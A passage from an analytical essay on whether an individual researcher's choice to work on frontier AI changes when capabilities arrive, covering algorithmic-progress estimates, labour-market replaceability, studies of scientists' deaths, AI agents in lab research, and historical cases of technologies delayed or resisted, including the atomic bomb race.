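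By the same numbers, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3, slightly more than half. But the estimate of k comes from only three families of models, and the plausible range for the contribution of methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the total. The corresponding range for the yearly efficiency gain is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Kaplan's claim, but also with the view that most of the progress came from chips.

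Other estimates are just as uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, but it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, not how quickly the frontier advances.

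### A few ideas account for most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with particular innovations removed. Most of the changes that developers had made to the transformer since 2017 reduced the computing power needed by less than half, and many by less than a third. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older design, but the measured figure was 7.9. These results are quite different from the steady supply of individually dispensable ideas that a sixfold yearly gain suggests.

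The older design was the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before the transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. They estimated by extrapolation that it was 77-fold at the scale typical of notable models in 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. The other large gain came from splitting the computing budget better between model size and data. Kaplan's 2020 rule had put too little into data, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with the Chinchilla rule.

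| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total (log scale) | Equivalent growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% | 4.2 years |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% | 11 months |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% | 8 months |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The last column is calculated from the growth in the computing power used to train notable models, which Gundlach and colleagues give as 4.1-fold a year. For a gain of m, the time is

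L = ln(m) / ln(4.1) years.

Missing an idea could delay the frontier by at most roughly L, because after that time developers could get the same result by using the old method with more chips. For an idea that improves efficiency 1.5-fold, L is about three and a half months. Hinton estimated that his own absence would have caused a delay of two weeks, which would correspond to an idea that improved efficiency by less than 6 percent.

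An idea's backup rate matters far more when L is long. If someone else would find the idea at a constant rate λ per year, a system due just after the idea's actual date would on average be late by

(1 − e^(−λL)) / λ years.

An idea that brings a 1.5-fold gain moves the date of a frontier system by a little over three months, whether the average wait for a second discoverer is two years or ten. The transformer moves it by about 1.8 years if the wait is two years, and by about 3.4 if it is ten. So the replaceability argument is strong for most people who publish AI papers, even when nobody else was close to the same idea. For the few people behind the largest gains, its strength depends heavily on whether somebody else was close.

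The figures for the transformer are probably too high, however, because Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM. Developers in 2017 could have used Facebook's convolutional translator instead. Nobody has measured how well that design performs at the scale of 2023 systems, but if it had achieved a tenth of the transformer's efficiency, L would have been about 1.6 years instead of 4.2.

The 352-fold figure is also a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the study infers gains at computing budgets about 100,000 times larger than those it tested. Researchers have spent years learning to train transformers well and much less time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models, which Ho and Berg estimate were worth about a tenfold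 increase in computing power on some tests. That would make L about 1.6 years for the reasoning model, another sign that the large gains come from a few ideas.

Gundlach and colleagues relied on rough estimates from other research for the effect of better data, but Patel and Han (2026) measured it directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and text collections from successive years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The earliest recipe, GPT-2's, already used the transformer, so the modest gain from recipes is consistent with what Gundlach and colleagues found for changes after 2017.

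Much of the data work was collecting more web pages and filtering them better. A company can test a filter by training a model on the result, so many teams could probably have made these improvements without any one person's insight. But Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They also think the main value of the newer recipes was that they made large computers usable at all. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and extra chips don't help until somebody fixes the problem. When an idea provides that kind of fix, L doesn't limit the delay, so finding the idea later can delay the frontier system by the same amount of time.

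### When a late idea catches up

If an idea is discovered later than it actually was, chips may continue to improve and accumulate in the meantime. This creates an overhang, a stock of computing power that existing methods can't fully use. Once someone finds the idea, developers can immediately apply it to larger computers than its actual discoverer had, so the frontier jumps and the delay shrinks or disappears.

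A late idea can delay one generation of models considerably without delaying the next. Suppose an idea is worth a fourfold gain, computing power also grows fourfold a year, and the idea comes two years late. L is one year. A system that was due six months after the idea's original date arrives a year late, because developers reach it with extra chips before they have the idea. A system due after 18 months arrives only six months late, as soon as the idea appears. The frontier gains a year's progress on the day the idea arrives, so anything due after two years or more is on time.

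A late discoverer could catch up completely only if companies would have accumulated the chips without the idea. This is a reasonable assumption for reasoning models. Companies were already building large data centres for ordinary chatbots, so if OpenAI had not found the method in 2024, someone who discovered it in 2026 could have used those. The assumption is much less safe for the transformer, which gave companies much of their reason to buy so many chips. Without it, some of that investment would probably have come later too, leaving a late discoverer with fewer chips to use.

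Developers must also be able to scale the idea up quickly. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. If developers have to solve a new problem at each scale, they must work through the scales one at a time, and part of the delay remains.

The jump is larger if an idea's benefit grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design that activates only part of a model for each word might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. Someone who discovered it once the larger runs were possible would see the fourfold gain immediately, while an earlier discoverer would have to wait for enough chips to train at that scale.

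Some ideas are of little use until models reach a certain size. In trial-and-error training, a model learns only if it sometimes gets an answer right. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that this training began to work for language models partly because they had become good enough to succeed occasionally before it started. Epoch AI similarly thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, someone who had the idea in 2019 could have had it several years later without delaying reasoning models.

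The need for scale also affects whether anyone else would have found the idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers may overlook an important method if its benefits are small on the computers they have. The chance of someone else finding it could then stay low for years and rise once several companies can afford large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large computers because companies kept building larger computers. If chips had improved more slowly, researchers might have looked for methods that worked well on small computers, and the transformer might not have been the most important idea.

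## What changes when one researcher declines the work

A researcher who turns down a job at a frontier company withholds years of work rather than a single idea, and the company will usually try to hire someone else. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that people should therefore measure their impact by comparing themselves with whoever would otherwise have had the job.

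His example is Sophie, a graduate who could become a charity doctor in a poor country. If she would save ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, taking the post saves one extra life a week. If she instead took a well-paid job and donated most of her salary, nearly all the good her donations did would be additional, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have given very little.

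MacAskill applies the same comparison to harmful work. An engineer at a petrochemical company helps emit carbon dioxide, but somebody else would do the job if she refused. He argues that she makes people worse off only if the company emits more with her than it would with her replacement. By this reasoning, a researcher who joins an AI company speeds up AI only to the extent that they outperform the next candidate.

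MacAskill says in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex, but that this doesn't matter for his philosophical point. The complications still affect how much difference a researcher makes. In his comparison, he assumes that the company will hire someone nearly as good, and that nothing is lost where that person would otherwise have worked.

### How far ahead the first choice is

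MacAskill expects the replacement in a competitive field to be only a little less effective, though in a rougher calculation he assumes that just half the benefit of a charity job would have happened anyway. Whether competition narrows the gap depends on how ability is distributed. If 99 people apply for a post and their yearly output would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 units, the best applicant will be, on average, one unit ahead of the second-best.

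If the applicants' output follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 units, most would produce little and a few would produce a great deal. The best of the 99 can expect to produce about 52 units and the second-best about 42. This expected gap of 10 units stays the same however many people apply.

Employers can't know in advance how much an applicant will produce. If interviews predict this poorly, the expected gap in output between the first choice and the runner-up shrinks, and the runner-up sometimes turns out to produce more.

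80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity that MacAskill co-founded, helped popularise the replaceability argument and later qualified it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it wrote that people with a good personal fit for a job are "probably not especially replaceable", and recommended asking a potential employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. The answer would be useful evidence of whether you would be replaced, since some companies have a fixed number of posts to fill, while others hire anyone who is good enough and would employ one person fewer.

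### The chain of replacements

When one researcher declines a job, the runner-up who takes it usually leaves another job undone. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls the comparison between a person and their immediate replacement the "Simple Analysis". He criticises it because a chain of people may change jobs, which he calls the "Iteration Effect". He develops a "Sophisticated Analysis" that considers the effect of each step in the chain.

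Suppose Ada is a frontier company's first choice and Ben is the runner-up. If Ada accepts, Ben works for a smaller AI company. If she declines, Ben takes the frontier post and the smaller company hires Chloe, who would otherwise have worked outside AI. Their yearly contributions to AI progress, in arbitrary units, might be:

| | Frontier company | Smaller company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada accepts | Ada, 10 | Ben, 5 | 15 |
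| Ada declines | Ben, 9 | Chloe, 3 | 12 |

When Ada declines, the field loses (10 − 9) + (5 − 3) = 3 units, because Ben replaces her and the less productive Chloe replaces him at the smaller company. Comparing Ada only with Ben would miss two of those units. If each researcher were equally productive in every job, Ben's output would cancel out, and the loss would be Ada's output minus Chloe's. In a long chain of replacements, the relevant comparison is therefore with the last person to enter the field, who may be much less able than the runner-up.

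The calculation assumes that Ada leaves AI. If she joins a rival company instead, she displaces somebody there and the field may lose nothing. Amodei and Brown, for instance, left OpenAI but went on building frontier models at Anthropic. A full moral accounting would also include what Chloe would have done outside AI.

### How many researchers the field loses

The chain can also stop before anyone like Chloe joins, because a company that has to pay more to attract a substitute may decide to hire fewer people. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference guide, explains that economists often study replaceability through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent.

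Let e_s be the percentage by which the number of people willing to work in a field grows when pay rises by one percent. Let e_d be the percentage by which the number that employers want to hire falls. If the field employs L people and one of them withdraws, pay rises by some small fraction g. The higher pay attracts e_s·g·L newcomers and leads employers to cut e_d·g·L posts. Together these must account for the one person who left:

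e_s·g·L + e_d·g·L = 1, so g·L = 1 / (e_s + e_d).

Total employment therefore falls by

e_d·g·L = e_d / (e_s + e_d).

If the elasticity of demand for researchers (e_d) is 1, employers spend about the same total on salaries whatever the rate of pay. When one researcher declines the work, the field then loses 1/1.5, or 0.67 of a worker, if the supply elasticity is 0.5, and 1/5, or 0.2 of a worker, if it is 4. The field loses nobody only if employers insist on a fixed number of staff or if unlimited newcomers are available at the going rate. So the claim that "someone else will take the job" is usually partly true.

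Even a loss of 0.2 would weaken MacAskill's conclusion about the petrochemical engineer. If her refusal leaves the company with fewer engineers, and fewer engineers means lower emissions, then her joining makes people worse off, even if she is no better at the job than anyone else.

Nobody has established how elastic the supply of frontier AI researchers is. It is probably inelastic over a year or two, because people need time to train, and more elastic over a decade, as high salaries attract students. If so, a refusal would have its greatest effect in the first year or two. But if many qualified applicants were already waiting, supply would be elastic immediately.

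For an ordinary employee of a large company, either fraction amounts to very little time. Tadepalli's formula gives research labour an exponent of 0.55, so a company with 1,000 equally productive researchers slows by about 0.055 percent if it loses one, and a year's progress takes about five hours longer. If the labour market offsets a third of the loss, as in the first case above, the delay is about three hours.

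The formula treats workers as interchangeable. It can be adapted for someone who does as much as five average researchers by counting their departure as the loss of five, but only if five average researchers could do the same work together. That may be true of testing many small changes to a model, but it is much more doubtful for an idea that none of the five would have had.

### When scientists die or lose their posts

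To learn how well others make up for the loss of an able researcher, economists have studied unexpected deaths, which have little to do with how well the researcher's field was doing. *Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) examined 112 leading life scientists who died prematurely and suddenly, and compared their co-authors with similar researchers whose own eminent co-authors had lived. After the deaths, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The loss was larger for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's, which suggests that they had relied on that scientist for ideas they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

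A field doesn't necessarily decline when a lost scientist's co-authors publish less. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared them with similar fields whose stars survived. The dead scientists' collaborators published fewer papers in those fields. Papers by everyone else rose by just over 8 percent, and the additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a living leader.

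This suggests that a field can benefit after losing its star, but it only partly supports the replaceability argument. The newcomers drew on a different body of earlier research, so they were probably not making the discoveries the star would have made. The study also suggests that a prominent researcher can hold other people back. If so, comparing the star with a single replacement overstates the star's contribution, because several people might have started work once the star was gone.

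Teams also become less productive when a member dies. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), used American tax and patent records to study nearly 5,000 inventors who died early. Eight years later, their surviving co-inventors were earning 4 percent less than similar inventors who had not lost a co-inventor, and were producing 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams, whose members had become more productive by working together for years. Someone who declines a job has not yet built such a partnership with the company's staff, so refusing at the start probably harms the company less than leaving later.

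From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, including nearly a fifth of Germany's mathematicians. Some departments lost many people and others none, and universities could try to replace those they had lost. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Fabian Waldinger found that losing 10 percent of a department's scientists reduced its output by about 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect of losing 10 percent of its buildings to Allied bombing. Departments recovered from the bombing, but those that had lost scientists were still less productive in 1980.

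The German departments that lost scientists seem to have suffered mainly because they failed to hire equally good successors. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found that the scientists who stayed were no less productive, even after losing very distinguished colleagues in their department. Scientists who left Germany could also contribute elsewhere. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that American patenting rose by 31 percent in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States.

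None of these studies shows what would have happened if an eminent scientist had chosen another career at 22. By the time the stars died, they had published their early work and trained students, and the field still had both. The estimates therefore leave out much of the difference a whole career makes. But a field that never had a particular star would have had more time to adapt.

### What very high pay shows

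AI companies' hiring suggests that they consider their best researchers hard to replace. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported the following month that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years, after he had rejected an offer of half as much. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left to help found a rival, Thinking Machines Lab.

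These offers would make little sense if the next candidate were just as good and would accept an ordinary salary. But a company can rationally pay this much for a very small advantage. Deitke's package comes to about $62.5 million a year, which a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing would recover if he made its chips 0.125 percent more productive.

With computing power growing 4.1-fold a year, a 0.125 percent gain is equal to about eight hours of progress. By the same arithmetic, someone who brought the frontier forward by two weeks, as Hinton thinks he may have done, would be worth almost $3 billion a year to the company. So a researcher's salary can be enormous even if the technology would arrive on almost the same day without them.

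A researcher's pay can also reflect competition between companies. Suppose two companies are level, and hiring a certain researcher would put either one a month ahead. If that lead is worth $1 billion in profit, each company would pay up to $1 billion for the researcher, though the technology would arrive at most a month sooner. The offer then depends on how much the lead is worth to the company, which may have little to do with how long anyone else would wait for the technology.

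High pay for AI researchers is decent evidence that their supply can't grow much in the short run. If hundreds of equally capable people were ready to start, companies could compete without paying nearly this much. But high salaries also encourage people to enter the field, which makes today's researchers easier to replace in a few years.

### When AI does part of the research

A company that can't find a substitute may now be able to give some of the work to AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, based on ratings by the company's own models, that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's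 research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People were still supervising Claude.

In November, OpenAI published newer figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending as much as $23,000. At $2,400 a day, agents cost about $600,000 per working year, comparable to the cost of employing another researcher.

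How well agents can fill a gap depends on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often they finished without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% |

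AI agents make some people much more replaceable than others. A company could probably manage without one of the staff who watch training runs, but someone has to decide which runs are worth starting. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning is a minimal share of what its agents write. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. People who are unusually good at those tasks would then become harder to replace.

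The elasticity formula can be misleading here if it is applied to the number of researchers. When AI agents are close substitutes for researchers, a company may respond to a refusal by employing one fewer person and buying more agent time, so headcount falls but the work still gets done. A better measure is the total supply of research work, including work by agents. That supply is more elastic than the supply of people, but it is still limited because agents and experiments need the same chips.

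In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to trial-and-error training of Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline. Similarly, when a researcher leaves, colleagues can probably use the chips that the researcher would have used, though their experiments may be less useful.

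AI may also be speeding up research more than any amount of hiring could. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't fully check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

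Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, calculates what a doubling of the pace would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Growth in the chips used for training did not explain the acceleration, so methods must have been improving roughly two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally for finding better methods, the effect of labour grows only with the square root of its quantity, so research labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her very uncertain estimate to about tenfold. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched this however many people it hired.

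A tenfold productivity gain from AI doesn't necessarily make each researcher ten times harder to replace. If AI helps everyone equally, one person in a team of 1,000 still supplies a thousandth of the labour, and losing them still makes a year's progress take about five hours longer, though more progress now happens in those five hours.

### Whether capability researchers are interchangeable

People who worry about AI disagree over whether one person's work on capabilities (what AI systems can do) makes much difference. For *Anonymous advice*, the charity 80,000 Hours put a version of this question to 22 people it considered well informed, and 11 replied.

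One respondent argued that companies already have incentives to do far more capabilities work than the charity's readers could add. Another thought people early in their careers would probably do more good by learning useful skills at an AI company than harm through junior-level work. A third pointed out that some projects closely resemble work others are already doing, and told students not to worry, since the vast majority of their projects don't matter very much. These views fit the finding that most changes to the transformer brought only small gains, and they are persuasive when applied to someone who would join a large team working on a well-known problem.

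Other respondents thought the harm of bringing dangerous systems closer outweighed such benefits. One said that teams that promise secrecy tend to publish enough clues for others to work out their methods. Another objected to researchers showing off exciting results, because this attracts new people and companies to the field. The replaceability argument usually assumes that one person's participation doesn't change how everyone else behaves. If a researcher's success persuades ten others to join, comparing that researcher with the next candidate misses most of the researcher's influence, unless the next candidate would have persuaded as many.

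The same concern applies to people who do no research. One of the more moderate respondents said that raising money for an AI company, or generating excitement about its results, has an unusually large effect on overall capabilities. Some of the people who do this are easy to replace, but a fundraiser who persuades an investor to put money into AI that would otherwise have gone elsewhere has brought in funding that another fundraiser might not have.

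The two sides are partly describing different people. An engineer who joins an established project probably changes the date of a frontier system by hours. Jakob Uszkoreit, who pursued self-attention while colleagues doubted it, may have changed it by much more. Neither the employer nor the recruit can reliably tell in advance whether the recruit will be another Uszkoreit. If one recruit in a thousand goes on to bring the frontier forward by a year, that chance alone averages almost nine hours per recruit, more than the five hours the earlier calculation gave for an average researcher.

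## Whether a technology's arrival is fixed

Even if each engineer is replaceable, the whole field is not, so its members may instead claim that the technology was coming no matter what people chose. Barnett and colleagues make the fullest recent case for this in an October 2025 essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs.

### The case for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues predict that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers only delay the water.

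In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by passing an electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Like Merton, Barnett and colleagues treat such simultaneous discoveries as the normal pattern, and conclude that inventions follow almost spontaneously once the necessary conditions are in place.

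When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax bureaucracies and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer from this that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare it to how vertebrates and cephalopods, such as the octopus, separately evolved similar camera-like eyes.

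They then list failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years.

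Some technologies do seem to have been held back. The essay's explanation is that governments can restrain a technology if something else does the job about as well for nearly the same price. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas, but nothing comparable could replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. Barnett and colleagues put full automation in the same class as nuclear weapons, because a country that declined it would quickly fall behind.

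The essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Something inevitable can still be accelerated, just as people pay for faster delivery of parcels that would arrive anyway. Barnett and colleagues think automation will do so much good that it should come sooner. But a company that recruits engineers to accelerate a technology evidently expects them to change when it arrives, so an engineer can't conclude from the essay that joining makes no difference.

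It also gives no date for full automation and concedes that people may be able to delay a technology. The replaceability argument depends on more than eventual arrival, because a technology that is certain to arrive could still be 50 years away.

### What the evidence can support

When two people make the same discovery, it shows that the discovery was within reach of people looking for it. Hall and Héroult were both looking for a cheap way to make aluminium, which promised to make its discoverer rich. Their success doesn't show whether anything could have stopped people from looking. Defenders of inevitability may reply that nothing can when the reward is large enough. That may be true, but it is a claim about incentives and law enforcement, and examples of simultaneous discovery can't establish it.

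In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published the same month, Drago agrees that one technology often leads many clever people to the next, but he denies that this settles which technologies they will pursue. The Aztecs, for instance, put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Historians often attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

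The Aztecs also had no iron, which people in Europe and Asia had been smelting for more than 2,500 years by 1519. If societies converge with gaps that long, we can learn very little from convergence about when a technology will arrive. But the Aztecs could do without iron for so long partly because none of their neighbours had it. After Cortés arrived, he and his allies conquered the Aztec capital within about two years. Frontier AI companies watch one another constantly, so forgoing something useful is much harder for them than for an isolated society.

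Drago gives several examples of people speeding up a technology's arrival. Governments subsidised renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, and the United States reached the Moon far sooner than markets would have taken it there. He counts AI as another example, because Google published the transformer without an obvious profit motive and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. These are good reasons to doubt that technologies must come in a fixed order, but weaker evidence that people can keep one from arriving. A single rich government can pay for a Moon landing, whereas preventing a technology requires everyone who could build it to hold back.

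Drago also calls the Mechanize thesis unfalsifiable, because its supporters can say that any technology people developed offered a decisive advantage and that any technology they gave up did not. This is a fair complaint about how the essay treats history, but the thesis can be tested. It would be seriously weakened if people gave up a technology whose advantages were large, quick and obvious beforehand.

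Both sides have a commercial interest in this argument. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work on behalf of individual people instead of replacing them, and he would also benefit if talented engineers believed him.

### Technologies people have delayed or given up

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human cloning, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it. Barnett and colleagues admit that this appears to be a genuine counterexample, but they argue that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

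The point about advantage is convincing. A government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait more than 20 years for the clone to grow up, so cloning is a poor guide to whether companies can resist a technology that would make them money next year. But the point about time weakens their case, because if a generation without cloning doesn't count against inevitability, then an inevitable technology can still be delayed by 30 years. Someone who brought a dangerous technology forward by that much would have made an enormous difference.

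Nuclear power is a better-documented case. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares four countries. France gets 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. In the United States, regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to phase out its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and shut down the last on 15 April 2023 (MIT Climate, *Inside Germany's power struggle over nuclear energy*, 2023).

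According to research cited by AI Impacts, closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was worth only about $0.2 billion a year. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since called the final shutdown a "serious strategic mistake", according to The European's *What Germany’s Energiewende teaches Europe about power, risk and reality*.

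Even so, Barnett and colleagues are largely right about nuclear power. AI Impacts estimates that under better regulation, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion a year. That is about 4 percent of the roughly $400 billion Americans spend on electricity each year, which makes coal a close substitute if one ignores the pollution. The countries that rejected nuclear power also didn't keep the technology from arriving, since it already existed and others went on using it.

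Restricting a technology's use can also slow its improvement. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more. After about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply. Something similar could happen in AI, where income from today's models helps pay for the chips that train the next ones.

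Substitutes don't explain two other cases in the same research as well. One is geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, yet opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments. The other is human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought forward the Covid-19 vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first one for a Covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Ethics boards expect more blame for a trial that goes wrong than credit for one that saves time.

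| Technology | Was there a good substitute? | Who would have gained? |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | For most parents, yes | Few people, after decades |
| Nuclear power | Yes, apart from pollution | Partly power companies, partly the public |
| Geoengineering | Nothing as fast and cheap | Most of the world |
| Challenge trials | Ordinary trials, but slower | Mostly patients |

AI Impacts considers the last column the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation. A vaccine maker, for example, could not have collected most of the value of ending a pandemic a month early. The cases therefore suggest that people can hold back even a technology with no close substitute if nobody can keep much of the benefit. Frontier AI developers could keep more of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions that Anthropic spoke of a $30 trillion market as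 it prepared to sell shares to the public.

These cases can't show how often people resist a valuable technology, since AI Impacts was looking for examples of resistance. Its wider list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes chemical and biological weapons as cases still to be investigated. The history of biological weapons supports both sides of the argument. The United States renounced them in 1969 and appears to have kept its word, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

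### Rivals in the race for the atomic bomb

Barnett and colleagues say nuclear weapons are the true test. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin. A bomb would be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split several more, and by early 1939 teams in New York and Paris were trying to find out whether it did.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, did not want Germany to learn how many neutrons a split atom releases. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a research team in Paris, raising the possibility of secrecy. Joliot's team published its first results in March. When Szilard's colleagues cabled a firmer proposal at the end of that month, the French team replied that it was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. On 22 April the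 team published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split atom.

Joliot's reply was a version of the replaceability argument, and he had some grounds for it. Szilard's experiment had also found the neutrons, and physicists in Leningrad were working on the same question. But two days after the April paper, the Hamburg scientists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the German war ministry that nuclear physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any in use, and that the first country to have it would gain an unsurpassable advantage. Secrecy in New York and Paris could not have hidden the neutrons for long, but it might have delayed such warnings by months.

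Secrecy worked better once more scientists agreed to it. In 1940 American physicists began to withhold papers on uranium. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded in 1941 that graphite would not work. German researchers relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce, and they never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, because the German project also had far less money and staff than the American one.

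American and British scientists had good reasons to fear that Germany was ahead. Its scientists had discovered fission, it had access to uranium, and it had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. Yet in 1942, the year Fermi's reactor first ran in Chicago, the German army gave up control of its project because it did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war. The Allies did not learn how far behind Germany was until late 1944, when investigators found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the United States had spent most of the roughly $2 billion that its bomb would cost. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed.

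Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described to Soviet intelligence in 1945.

Espionage probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by two or three years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American design. Soviet scientists had a better design of their own, but they copied the proven American one first and tested theirs in 1951. A shortage of uranium also limited how much the stolen drawings could help, because the bomb needed plutonium and the reactors that made plutonium needed uranium.

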